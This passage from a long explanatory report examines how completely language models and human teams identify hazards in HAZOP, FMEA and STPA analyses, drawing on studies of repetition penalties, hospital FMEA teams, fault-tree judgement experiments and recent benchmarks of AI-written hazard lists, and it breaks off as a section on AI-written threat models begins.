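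The reduction grows quickly on a long list. The counts in this table are invented.

| Token | Times already written | Logit falls by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "acid" | 1 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| "loss" | 3 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| "battery" | 10 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| Line break | 20 | 10.5 | 0.00003 |

The last row could matter most. A list needs a line break after every item, and the penalty on line breaks grows with each one. The token that ends the answer has no penalty, because the model has not used it yet. Based on the formula, a high frequency penalty should make the model more likely to end a long list early or run the items together in a paragraph.

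Experiments with a speech model show a comparable side effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and speak at the same time. In 40 test conversations of 20 minutes each, one such model fell into repetition 34 times and prolonged silence 4 times. With a standard repetition penalty, it fell into repetition only 5 times but prolonged silence 21 times. The penalty used a different formula and the model was producing speech, so these numbers do not apply to hazard lists, but the experiments show that discouraging repetition can make a model stop producing anything.

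Some newer methods are more selective. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a rule called DRY that penalises a token only if it would extend a sequence that has already occurred. This should penalise "loss of ventilation" less, because it repeats only the opening "loss of". Several popular programs for running open models include DRY, among them llama.cpp and text-generation-webui.

The older penalties are available only on some services and models. As of August 2025, Microsoft's documentation listed both as unsupported for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* reported the same for o1, o3, o4 and GPT-5, but a user in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, found that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted both. On Drupal.org, a site for web developers, a maintainer had removed both settings for OpenAI's 5.x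 models because they were not allowed.

Other companies' products may still pass these settings to the model. Box's *ai llm endpoint params openai* page includes both penalties, with example values of 1.5. At those values, three uses of "loss" would lower its logit by 6 and divide its odds by about 400. These pages mostly describe GPT-5 and earlier models, and the rules for GPT-6 may be different. A penalty is unlikely to explain a gap in a list from one of OpenAI's reasoning models, but the setting is worth checking in an open model or a product built on someone else's model.

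### Interference among facts in the prompt

Several studies of "interference" in language models measure something other than missing hazards, although they sound relevant. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of changing values for 46 categories, like a patient's blood pressure readings, and asked for the latest value in each. Each category had between 3 and 400 values. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of values, and the models typically answered with an outdated one. Telling them to ignore the earlier values helped very little.

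Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value given for a category. With three values per category, the models got about 94% right in both cases. With 300, they got 25% of the first values and 3% of the latest ones. Every model scored better overall on first values than on latest ones, whereas in people new information usually disrupts memory of old information more than the reverse.

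Related facts can also make a model accept false ones. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave models facts about who was where and then asked about true and false pairings. When each person or place appeared in more facts, the models still recognised nearly all the true pairings but accepted more of the false ones.

In these experiments, the right answer is in the prompt, and the model makes mistakes because other text in the prompt competes with it. A hazard the model leaves out of a list was usually never in the prompt, so these experiments are not evidence that listed hazards suppress unlisted ones. If anything, the models give outdated values because they suppress them too little. The finding still matters to a team that keeps its hazard log in a long chat, since a model asked for a hazard's current rating may give an old one.

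### Predictions for hazard lists

None of these researchers asked a model for hazards, so what follows is inference.

Models probably tend to miss whole groups of hazards more than close neighbours of the hazards they have listed. Listing "acid burns" should make a model, unlike a person, more likely to list "acid mist", and the model should stay with chemical hazards until few of them are active. If it then ends the list, it may leave out the blocked exit or the eye-rinsing station. The fictional list for the battery-charging room follows this pattern. The prediction is less certain for hazards than for animals, because hazards belong to less obvious groups and a model may have learned standard checklists that already move from one group to the next.

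When suppression causes a model to omit a hazard, the missing hazard should usually be one that begins with the same word as a listed one, or a close variant of it. A model that has written "ventilation fails" might be slightly less likely to start another item with "ventilation", even though a missing ventilation alarm is a separate hazard. Suppression is a poor explanation for a missing hazard that shares no words with the rest of the list. The effect is probably small in strong models, since models can repeat a word when the meaning calls for it.

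Repetition penalties should do the most harm to structured lists. A HAZOP repeats its guide words, and an FMEA repeats the names of parts. A penalty would discourage the repetition that makes these methods thorough, so it makes sense to set it to zero for them.

On the present evidence, a model is more likely to miss hazards because it fails to reach a group than because it suppresses items it has already listed. But the evidence from inside models comes from small ones and from Llama 3.3 70B, none of which reasons before answering. A reasoning model may draft its hazards before writing the final list, and it then has to copy items already in the text instead of suppressing them. The experiment with repeated countries suggests that models can do this, but it does not show whether a reasoning model would carry all the hazards from a draft of forty into its final list.

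Reasoning could also help a model notice that it has skipped emergencies and go back to them, but it does not fix every problem of this kind. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests, the reasoning model o1 ranked first of 39 models at recalling the first value and 35th at recalling the latest.

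## How much human hazard studies miss

It is fairer to compare a language model's hazard list with what trained people find when they study the same system than with a complete list, which nobody has. Trained people also miss many hazards. In *Results Matter*, the consulting engineer MacGregor writes that accident investigations show that reviews of industrial processes overlook a significant number of hazards.

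It is harder to say how many they overlook, because the answer depends on what one compares them with.

### Three measures of a hazard study

Suokas's dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), evaluated HAZOP and work safety analysis, a method for finding hazards in people's tasks. It used three measures. Reliability is how much independent analysts agree when they study the same system. Coverage is the share of hazards known from other methods that the method being evaluated also finds. Validity is the share of contributors to real accidents that it finds.

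Coverage and validity are therefore both forms of recall, with different reference lists. A study can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose two teams examine the battery-charging room and list the same twelve hazards, but both miss the blocked exit. Their reliability is perfect. If an FMEA of the charger, fan and hoist also leaves out the exit, their coverage looks fine too. The omission would lower their validity only after a fire in which somebody could not get out. Finding a hazard that has not hurt anybody yet also does nothing to raise a team's validity.

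Suokas concluded that both methods produce a lot of information that helps prevent accidents, but have obvious deficiencies in finding what contributes to them.

### Accidents at process plants

In a later study, *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. To measure validity, they judged which contributors to the incidents each of four methods would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks at operators' mistakes) and MORT (which also covers management).

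Overall, the methods would have identified 55% of the contributors. The figure was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the process state were the hardest to find. The methods tended to cover management and information, but mostly in general terms. For example, an analysis might list poor communication but omit the fact that nobody tells the night shift about a broken fan.

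These figures are the two researchers' judgements of what the methods would have found, and they may be too high because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong. Decisions and Designs, Incorporated's *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), a summary of research for the US Defense Department, describes a strong hindsight bias, in which people who know how events turned out exaggerate how predictable they were. Another bias lowers the figures. A hazard that engineers find and remove never causes an accident, so accident records contain a disproportionate number of the hazards that people miss.

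Neither bias obviously explains why hazard studies did only half as well on management as on equipment. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a model that lists electricity and acid but leaves out shift changes shares a weakness with established human methods.

### Three construction projects

Builders often have to write a method statement before a job, describing how they will do it safely. Carter and Smith (2006), in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, checked method statements from three UK projects against the hazards the builders should have identified, given current knowledge. At best, the builders identified 89.9% of the hazards on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway work and general construction.

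No more than 6.7% of the statements on any project identified every hazard they should have. Such low rates are less surprising given that even small chances of missing a hazard add up over a whole document. If a job has ten hazards and the writer has an independent 90% chance of identifying each, the statement will be complete only 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). At 66.5% per hazard, it will be complete less than 2% of the time.

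All these percentages are upper limits, because a hazard that nobody in the industry knows about yet would not be on the reference list either.

### Two hospital teams, one process

In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) tested the method's reliability with two teams from the same English hospital trust. Both analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and held a series of 90-minute meetings.

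The two teams described the process in much the same way, and each identified 50 potential failures, but only 17 were on both lists. These included the wrong dose, the wrong patient and the wrong fluid for dissolving the drug. Together the teams found about 83 different failures. The count is approximate because Shebl sometimes had to match one broad failure on one list with several narrower ones on the other.

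The teams' membership seems to have affected what they covered. The first team included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step. The second had four pharmacists and put a pharmacy review into the process twice. The second team also planned for MRSA, bacteria that resist many antibiotics, while the first never mentioned it. Some human omissions may therefore be predictable from a team's membership.

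The two teams also disagreed about the importance of the 17 failures they both listed, and gave none of them the same overall FMEA score. The first team scored giving a dose at the wrong time at 100, while the second scored it at 576, its highest score. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. A hospital that acts only on its top five could therefore ignore a failure its team had correctly identified.

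A study at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital, *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, also used two teams. They found similar numbers of failure modes, 48 and 42, but in different places.

| Step in dispensing medicines | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the prescription | 1 | 2 |
| Check the prescription | 9 | 10 |
| Select pre-packed medicines and write instructions | 5 | 12 |
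| Label and fill packets | 13 | 9 |
| Hand over medicines with spoken instructions | 14 | 6 |
| Record accountable medicines | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 48 | 42 |

These counts give only an upper limit on how many failure modes the teams shared. If every failure mode on the shorter list at each step was also on the longer one, the two teams' lists would match on 33. At least 15 of Team A's 48 therefore had no one-to-one match in the same step on Team B's list.

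The teams could have agreed with each other and still been wrong, so *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the failures the two English teams had listed with incidents that staff at their hospitals had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 of the 22 relevant cases (59%). With so few incidents, the true share could plausibly be from about 40% to nearly 80%.

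Seven of the other nine incidents were missed doses, the most common type in the reports, and in the remaining two the prescription gave the wrong route into the body. Both teams had listed events that could cause a missed dose, such as the drug being out of stock or the patient having no cannula (the tube through which the drug enters a vein), so a more lenient scorer might have counted some of the seven as found.

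Experienced hospital staff know that patients sometimes miss doses, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for this omission, as it often is when a strong model omits a hazard. Applying the HAZOP guide word "no" to the step "give the drug" would have directly prompted the staff to consider missed doses.

### Where guide words lose completeness

Guide words seem to offer completeness because they replace an open question with a fixed set of combinations to check. If a plant has 30 sections and a team applies seven guide words to five quantities in each, there are 1,050 combinations. A team that has considered all of them can say exactly what it has covered.

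But a team can consider a combination and still miss some of the causes in it. In the battery room, a team that considers "no air flow" will probably list the failed fan, but it may not think of a tripped circuit breaker, or of somebody switching the fan off because it is noisy. The guide word provides the deviation, but the team still has to come up with the causes from memory, and people working from memory leave out things they know. Suokas identified this kind of search as one of the main sources of omissions, because the procedures of HAZOP and work safety analysis are closer to a heuristic, which tells people where to look, than to an algorithm, which would determine what they find.

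The team also has to decide what goes into the grid. At three minutes each, 1,050 combinations take more than 52 hours, and that covers only one mode of operation. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, reports that when its studies missed an accident, it was usually because the client had not agreed to examine startup, shutdown and maintenance during operation. It says 70–80% of major accidents happen during non-routine operation. If that is right, a team could fill in every cell for normal operation and still not examine the conditions in which most major accidents occur.

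The consultancy also says that a well-run HAZOP finds nearly all major accident scenarios in advance, which is far more than the 55% from the Finnish plants. Part of the difference may be that Suokas and Pyy counted every contributor to an incident, including minor disturbances, while the consultancy means whole scenarios for major accidents. But the consultancy sells these studies, and its claim is hard to test because anyone can say that a HAZOP that missed an accident was not well run.

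Design errors are also hard to find with guide words, because guide words prompt the team to look for deviations from the design. If the drawings for a charging room specify vents that are too small, the air flow can match the design and still be dangerous. A good team may notice this anyway, but the grid doesn't require them to check for it. This could be one reason design errors were among the hardest contributors to identify in the Finnish study.

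Suokas and Pyy recommended adding more detailed analyses of important human activities and systematically collecting experience from plants in operation. Both provide information that a team working from the plant's drawings does not have.

### A car that will not start

A gap in a hazard study does less harm if readers allow for it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people do in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012). They showed participants a fault tree for a car that will not start. The tree had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, the ignition system and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

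Other participants saw the same tree without three of its branches, so they should have counted the failures in those branches under "all other problems". Among people who were not mechanics, those who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the three branches hidden from the other group. The second group should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems". They put 14% there and attributed most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could still see.

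Experienced mechanics did better, but they still put only about half as many failures under "all other problems" as they should have. They presumably knew that an ignition fault can stop a car, but they did not fully allow for its absence from the diagram.

Decisions and Designs, Incorporated also report that adding more detail to the tree in the experiments had relatively little effect, but splitting one branch into two made the problems in it seem more important. Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler proposed in 1994, explains such results by assuming that people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

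Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing-branch effect:

- Availability: causes that the tree does not show are less likely to come to mind.
- Ambiguity: people are unsure where a cause belongs, so they may assign a cause from a missing branch to a visible one.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

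The experiments varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately had people think of causes and sort them into categories. Availability, or how easily causes came to mind, was a broad source of error, and unclear categories made it worse. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree should contain. This suggests that telling reviewers not to trust a model's list may do little good without also helping them think of what is missing.

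Having people think of more causes before they judge how much is missing may help, but the evidence is mixed. In research by Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff, summarized by Decisions and Designs, Incorporated, people estimated the sizes of categories. Listing every example they could remember improved their estimates in one task but not in another. According to the summary, the exercise could make people more confident without making them more accurate.

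*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that asking for many causes can backfire. People who thought of fewer reasons for a fault gave more weight to "all other problems" than people who thought of many. Finding many was difficult, which people apparently took as a sign that few others existed. This mainly affected those who knew little about the subject. People who knew more based their judgements on the causes they had recalled and were more accurate, though they also underestimated the missing branches. A non-expert reviewing a hazard list may therefore do better to look for a few further hazards than to struggle for a long list and conclude that nothing is left.

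### Scoring a model against a partial list

Because human studies miss so much, one team's list is a poor substitute for a complete one. If an evaluator used the first English hospital team's 50 failures as the reference list and scored the second team as if it were a model, the second team's recall would be 17 out of 50, or 34%. If the evaluator also counted every unmatched item as an error, the second team's precision would be 34% too, and it would be penalized for 33 failures that experienced hospital staff thought worth recording.

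An item that only the model listed may be a real hazard that the experts missed, or it may be something that cannot happen at the site. Comparing the lists can't show which it is, so someone who knows the site has to check.

In an invented example, experts list 40 hazards and a model lists 40 items, 24 of which match the experts'. Reviewers examine the model's other 16 and find that ten are real hazards and six are errors. Adding those ten to the experts' reference list changes every score.

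| | Before review, counting unmatched items as errors | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on the reference list | 40 | 50 |
| Model's recall | 24 of 40 (60%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Model's precision | 24 of 40 (60%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Experts' recall | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The scores after review are more accurate, but both recall figures are probably still too high because the new reference list omits hazards that both the experts and the model missed. The list also favours the model that contributed to it. If a second model finds ten other real hazards, it gets no credit for them until somebody reviews its unmatched items. An evaluator comparing several models should therefore have the unmatched items from all of them reviewed before calculating any scores, preferably by people who don't know which model wrote each item.

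Scoring a second human team in the same way would give the evaluator a realistic standard. In the hospital study, a model that listed 50 failures and matched 20 of the first team's would have had a recall of only 40% but still done better than the second team.

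## What AI-written engineering hazard lists leave out

Researchers have had language models write HAZOP worksheets, FMEA tables and STPA analyses since 2023, but few have scored the results carefully. Most checked whether the items on a model's list were right, which measures precision, so a model could pass by listing only five obvious hazards. Only a handful of studies come close to measuring recall, although expert reviewers in several others noted what was missing.

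### Worksheets that resemble an expert's

A model can write a HAZOP worksheet that looks very much like an expert's and still get most of the scenarios wrong. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same standard prompt and the same drawing of a plant's pipes, valves and instruments. Each model wrote worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with one prepared by experts.

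All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The two scores can probably differ this much because HAZOP worksheets repeat so much of the same language. A model can write "valve fails closed" and "loss of cooling" as an engineer would and still connect the valve to the wrong vessel.

A scenario is "valid" here if it makes sense, so the figure is a kind of precision. It differs from validity in Suokas's sense, which depends on real accidents. The similarity score compares texts and does not count hazards, so it isn't recall either.

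Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. About 13 of those would be valid if its share of valid scenarios was the highest of the four models, and six or seven if it was the lowest. These counts don't show how many of the serious accidents on the experts' worksheet the valid scenarios covered.

The models also leaned heavily towards procedures when they listed safeguards. In the battery-charging room, that would mean telling staff to check the fan every morning but not suggesting an alarm that sounds when it stops. This gap in the safeguards can also hide a hazard, because a team that reads "staff check the fan" may not ask what happens if nobody does.

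Models do sometimes suggest more design changes than procedures, though. When Collier and colleagues sorted 114 safety measures that ChatGPT 3.5 had suggested for six consumer products, they put 63 under removing the hazard through design, 17 under guards and protective equipment, and 34 under warnings and training. The choice of products may explain this, since people don't follow an operating procedure to use a household hammer. Many of the design ideas were impractical, and one expert objected to a suggestion to build eye protection into the hammer.

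Precision matters more as models get faster. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a multi-step workflow at the Technical University of Denmark that writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. A team that spent three minutes checking each row would need ten hours, and it still would not have checked for hazards the model left out.

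Liang and Sin relied on expert opinion and comparisons between workflows because few industrial HAZOPs are available as a reference. This shortage probably explains why so few researchers report recall. Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow* that companies also keep their incident databases private to avoid liability and protect intellectual property, although those records could show what an analysis missed.

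Expert review is the usual substitute. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a system expert judged the coverage and accuracy of a model's HAZOP of portable equipment for producing drinking water. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compared models' hazard analyses and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers, and concluded that models are better suited to helping with documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge than to replacing the engineers.

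### The few figures close to recall

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) provides the closest thing to a recall figure for failures. Researchers had a language model write reports diagnosing aircraft engine faults, then measured how many of the causal chains from fault to effects in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) the reports covered. Reports that relied on the model's own knowledge covered 34.3% of the chains. Coverage rose to 70.6% when the researchers gave the model knowledge from the FMEA.

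The researchers concluded that the model's own knowledge could not systematically cover such specialised chains. That may be right, but the rise doesn't prove it, because the supplied text would also help the model produce chains it had stored but failed to list. The reports still left out 29% of the chains. If those were in the supplied text, the model omitted them even though they were in its prompt.

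These figures may make the model look worse than it would on a hazard list. A report on one engine fault can reasonably leave out chains that have little to do with that fault, but a hazard list for the whole engine should include them.

In a second test, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*) built an STPA tool around a language model and had the tool analyse its own design. They scored the analysis against 29 principles for running such a tool safely, such as keeping an audit log. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 26 principles (90%), and a weaker pair of models covered 15 (52%).

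The 90% figure does not show that the tool would do as well on a chemical plant. The principles were the researchers' own, the tool's instructions already contained them, and a program checked whether the analysis covered each one by searching for matching words. The comparison between models is more useful than the totals. With the same tool and scoring, the stronger models left out far less, so gaps found in an old model may be smaller in a new one.

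On 4 November 2023, Collier and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 to identify "the failure modes or injury pathways" for each of their six products. Thirteen product-safety professionals then gave 24 assessments of the lists, covering every product except bath toys. They rated the completeness of the failure modes as good or better in 19 of the 24 (79%).

That rating is an expert's opinion of a list they have just read, and the fault-tree experiments showed how unreliable such opinions are. One reviewer did notice a serious gap in the list for fire extinguishers. It named the key components but left out the pressure vessel, which holds the contents under pressure and needs regular inspection by an outside body. ChatGPT had almost certainly stored the fact that fire extinguishers are pressurised.

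A result of 100% can also depend on human help, so it may not show what an AI system would find on its own. *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) tested ChatGPT's risk assessments of motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and rotary printing presses under ISO 12100, an international standard for machine safety. The prompts included examples, and an expert reviewed the answers and sent ChatGPT corrections. After this feedback, its analyses agreed completely with the reference for all four machines.

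An expert who asks ChatGPT about a missing hazard has already found it, so complete agreement after feedback reflects the work of both the expert and the model. The paper's title fits this problem because it refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people who questioned him.

Iyenghar also reports that ChatGPT suggested scenarios beyond the reference. Similarly, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, Xu found that ChatGPT named failure modes of electric scooters and car seats that human analysts had missed. Even the two English hospital teams' lists overlapped little, so it is unsurprising that a model sometimes adds something new. But a model can add a few good items and still miss many of those in the reference.

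Multiple-choice tests avoid the shortage of reference lists, but the model only has to recognise the right hazard among the answers, which is easier than coming up with it. A model could do well on such questions and still fail to name the same hazards when given no options. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* combines 765 multiple-choice questions with 404 laboratory scenarios, and concludes that current models are far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

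### Details of the situation

The largest test of recent models is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 cases from risk assessments that certified safety engineers carried out for the car industry. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of these cases. In every case, the car malfunctions by producing drive force that nobody asked for, but the road, weather, speeds and surrounding traffic vary.

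The researchers gave each model the malfunction, the situation and three worked examples. The model had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk, and then rate the risk. The test shows which details a model leaves out when it turns a situation into a hazard, but not whether it would have thought of the malfunction or the situation on its own.

Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the descriptions against the engineers' on a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores closely tracked those of certified engineers. When given only the worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk. No model scored above 0.200 for the chain of events and how well it fitted the situation. Wu and colleagues write that the models generally describe hazardous events well, which is hard to reconcile with scores that low.

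The models usually named the malfunction correctly but left out what made the situation dangerous, such as a bend, a slippery surface, poor visibility or the position of other traffic. In one case, the engineers described a car that unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model left out the slope and the distance, describing a car that accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle in front.

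The published version of that case gives the model the 33 metres but doesn't mention a slope. So the model left out the distance even though it had it, and may never have been told about the slope. Better prompting might get the model to include the distance, but only somebody who knows the road can supply the slope.

Details like these affect whether a driver can stop in time, and so how seriously engineers treat the hazard. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, engineers rate each hazard's severity, exposure and controllability. Together, these ratings give the hazard's integrity level, which determines how strict the safety requirements will be. Hazards below the lowest level need only ordinary quality management. When Wu and colleagues gave the models worked examples alone, the models wrongly put 14.9% of the more serious cases in this bottom category. The figure rose to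 41.0% when the models were asked to write out their reasoning first.

A hazard that a model wrongly places in the bottom category stays on the list but carries no special safety requirements, which in practice is not much better than leaving it out. The result also counts against treating requests for more reasoning as a safe default, at least for rating hazards.

Product-safety experts noticed a similar loss of context in the lists that Collier and colleagues collected. One complained that ChatGPT rated the severity of poor drainage only 5 out of 10 because it counted damage to the product but not flooding in the house. Another objected that its advice was for workplaces, although the products were for consumers.

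Some tools reduce the problem by not asking the model to think of situations. LASAR, a system for assessing automotive hazards, takes them from a catalogue instead, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). A company may draw up the catalogue in advance or produce it with a method such as FMEA. This works as long as the catalogue is complete, so the risk of omissions moves to the stage when the catalogue is made.

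Missing local information can be hard to spot because a model may fill the gap with plausible details. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 for nuclear plant accident scenarios without giving it plant-specific data. The model wrote technically coherent scenarios with precise pressure settings, such as 1,865 and 585 pounds per square inch. The researchers warn that these settings may not belong to the same plant design. A reader could easily mistake such a scenario for an analysis of a real plant when it may combine details from several.

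### Parts without the system

STPA depends on seeing how the parts of a system affect each other, and chatbots have done poorly at this. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini, without human help, on STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause harm. ChatGPT gave fuller answers and kept more closely to the requested format, but neither model used systems thinking.

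Both also failed to follow up on their answers to earlier prompts. This is a serious problem in STPA because each step uses the results of the previous one. If an analyst identifies a hazard in the first step and then forgets it, nobody looks for the commands that could cause it.

Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, uploaded the *STPA Handbook* to ChatGPT and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The response lacked systems thinking. It listed component failures, such as a malfunction in the temperature control, instead of the states of the whole satellite that the handbook calls for, such as entering an unstable orbit.

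Thomas corrected ChatGPT's answers for two hours, over 22 prompts, and ended up with two acceptable hazards. Earlier human analysts had found three, so ChatGPT missed at least one of them. People new to STPA usually need one to three rounds of feedback. Thomas deliberately used simple prompts, and newer models would probably do better, but one of Thomas's warnings is still relevant, that most of the wrong answers would have looked reasonable to somebody without STPA training.

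The first studies, from 2023, found the same weakness with older models. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, described a water heater to ChatGPT and asked 78 questions based on STPA's guide phrases, such as whether sending a signal too early could make the water dangerously hot. Two analysts found something correct and useful in 50 of the 78 answers (64%). One answer wrongly stated that the valve letting water into the tank does not affect the temperature of the water coming out, when cold water entering the tank cools it.

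That study could not have measured recall, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of how well models find hazards. Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events besides the ones they had described, because in trial runs without that sentence it had named others, such as the water freezing. They had good reasons to keep the task narrow, but the instruction ruled out naming other events, which is what a test of recall would count.

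In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with published expert analyses of automatic emergency brakes and of a system that manages electricity demand. Prompts written for STPA made ChatGPT's results more relevant, but it still tended to be conservative and less comprehensive. It was inadequate without human help, though the researchers thought that a careful combination of experts and ChatGPT might outperform experts alone. Siddique cites another study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated, but this figure again doesn't measure how many it left out.

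### Skipped steps

A model can also omit part of the method, which makes gaps in the list more likely. Hildebrandt and Arigi asked Claude Opus 4.1 to analyse the nuclear scenarios it had written using IDHEAS-ECA, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for working out how operators might make mistakes. Both scenarios began with a burst tube in a steam generator. The second was harder for the operators because it added a stuck valve, a loss of outside power and fewer staff.

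Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis and found that Claude had listed human failures without first writing the story of the accident, setting out a timeline or analysing the operators' tasks. Human analysts use these steps to work out what operators have to do and when, so an analyst who skips them has little to check the list against.

Claude listed the same six failures for both scenarios. The experts did not call them wrong, but said that analysts usually treat two of them as a single failure, which already includes two of the others. By that count Claude found three failures, so an evaluator who only counted items would have credited it with twice as many.

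Claude also left gaps in the analysis without mentioning them. Under the method, the analyst should consider five functions for each failure, such as detecting a problem and carrying out an action. For one failure in the easier scenario, Claude considered only three and did not explain why. One of the experts thought Claude should have included a failure to carry out the action. Only a reader who knew the method could notice that two functions were missing. Tetteh and colleagues built their tool to prevent this by requiring the model to fill in every combination or explain why it does not apply.

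A newer model might well avoid skipping steps and mixing up methods, especially with the official worksheet in its prompt. Hildebrandt and Arigi concluded more than a year ago that models at the time could not follow such methods without explicit guidance, but they tested only one model on one type of accident.

### Omissions that recur

The table groups the gaps that these studies report. The grouping is rough, and one study can count towards several rows.

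| What models left out | Studies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions between parts, or states of the whole system | 3 | Kaya and colleagues: no systems thinking. Thomas: component failures instead of states of the satellite. Diemert and Weber: effect of incoming water on temperature |
| Steps of the method, or results of earlier steps | 3 | Hildebrandt and Arigi: no timeline or task analysis. Kaya and colleagues: earlier answers not followed up. Thomas: handbook rules forgotten |
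| Conditions at the site or in the situation | 2 | Wu and colleagues: bends, grip, visibility, traffic. Collier and colleagues: flooding in the house |
| Specialised causal chains | 1 | *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft*: about two thirds missing without the FMEA |
| Safeguards other than procedures | 1 | Lee and colleagues; the consumer products showed no such leaning |
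| A major component | 1 | Collier and colleagues: pressure vessel of a fire extinguisher |
| Management and organisational causes | 0 | No study counted them separately |

The counts are too small to rank the gaps by how common they are. The gap found in the most studies is that models describe parts but miss how those parts work together, though two of the three studies used models from 2023 and 2024. Fewer studies found that models lose situational detail, but the evidence is much better because the loss appeared in nine recent models. None of these studies includes the models that leading companies released in autumn 2026.

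The zero in the last row does not mean that models cover management well. Suokas and Pyy sorted the causes into groups, which let them show that human methods are weaker on management than on equipment. None of the studies of models sorted causes this way, so the battery-room list is still only a plausible guess about what a model would omit.

No study tested whether a hazard's position in the list, or the items before it, affects what a model leaves out. Thomas came closest to observing such an effect when ChatGPT kept repeating its first answers with a few words changed, even after Thomas asked it to start again. But Kaya and colleagues saw models make too little use of what they had already written, and neither study varied the earlier items to see what would change.

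Such an effect could be hidden in Diemert and Weber's results. ChatGPT gave at least partly useful answers to five of six questions about the simplest water heater, 20 of 28 about a more complicated one and 25 of 44 about the most complicated. The researchers attributed the decline to complexity. But ChatGPT keeps earlier questions and answers in its context during a chat, so if they asked all the questions about each heater in a single chat, the most complicated heater also had the longest chat.

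## What AI-written lists of security threats and harms to people leave out

People now ask language models to list everything an attacker might try and everyone an AI system might hurt. Engineers can use the drawing of a plant or machine to limit what they have to consider, but no drawing covers all possible attacks or everyone who could be harmed. Security lists are easier to score because researchers can test a model on software whose flaws they already know.

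### Threat models

A threat model is a list of the ways somebody could attack a system. Teams usually write one from a diagram, before anyone looks for faults in the code. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) measured how complete such lists are, using two practice applications deliberately built with flaws. They gave GPT-5 diagrams and descriptions of the applications under new names, in case the originals were in its training data. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat on the list described it or the condition that made it possible.

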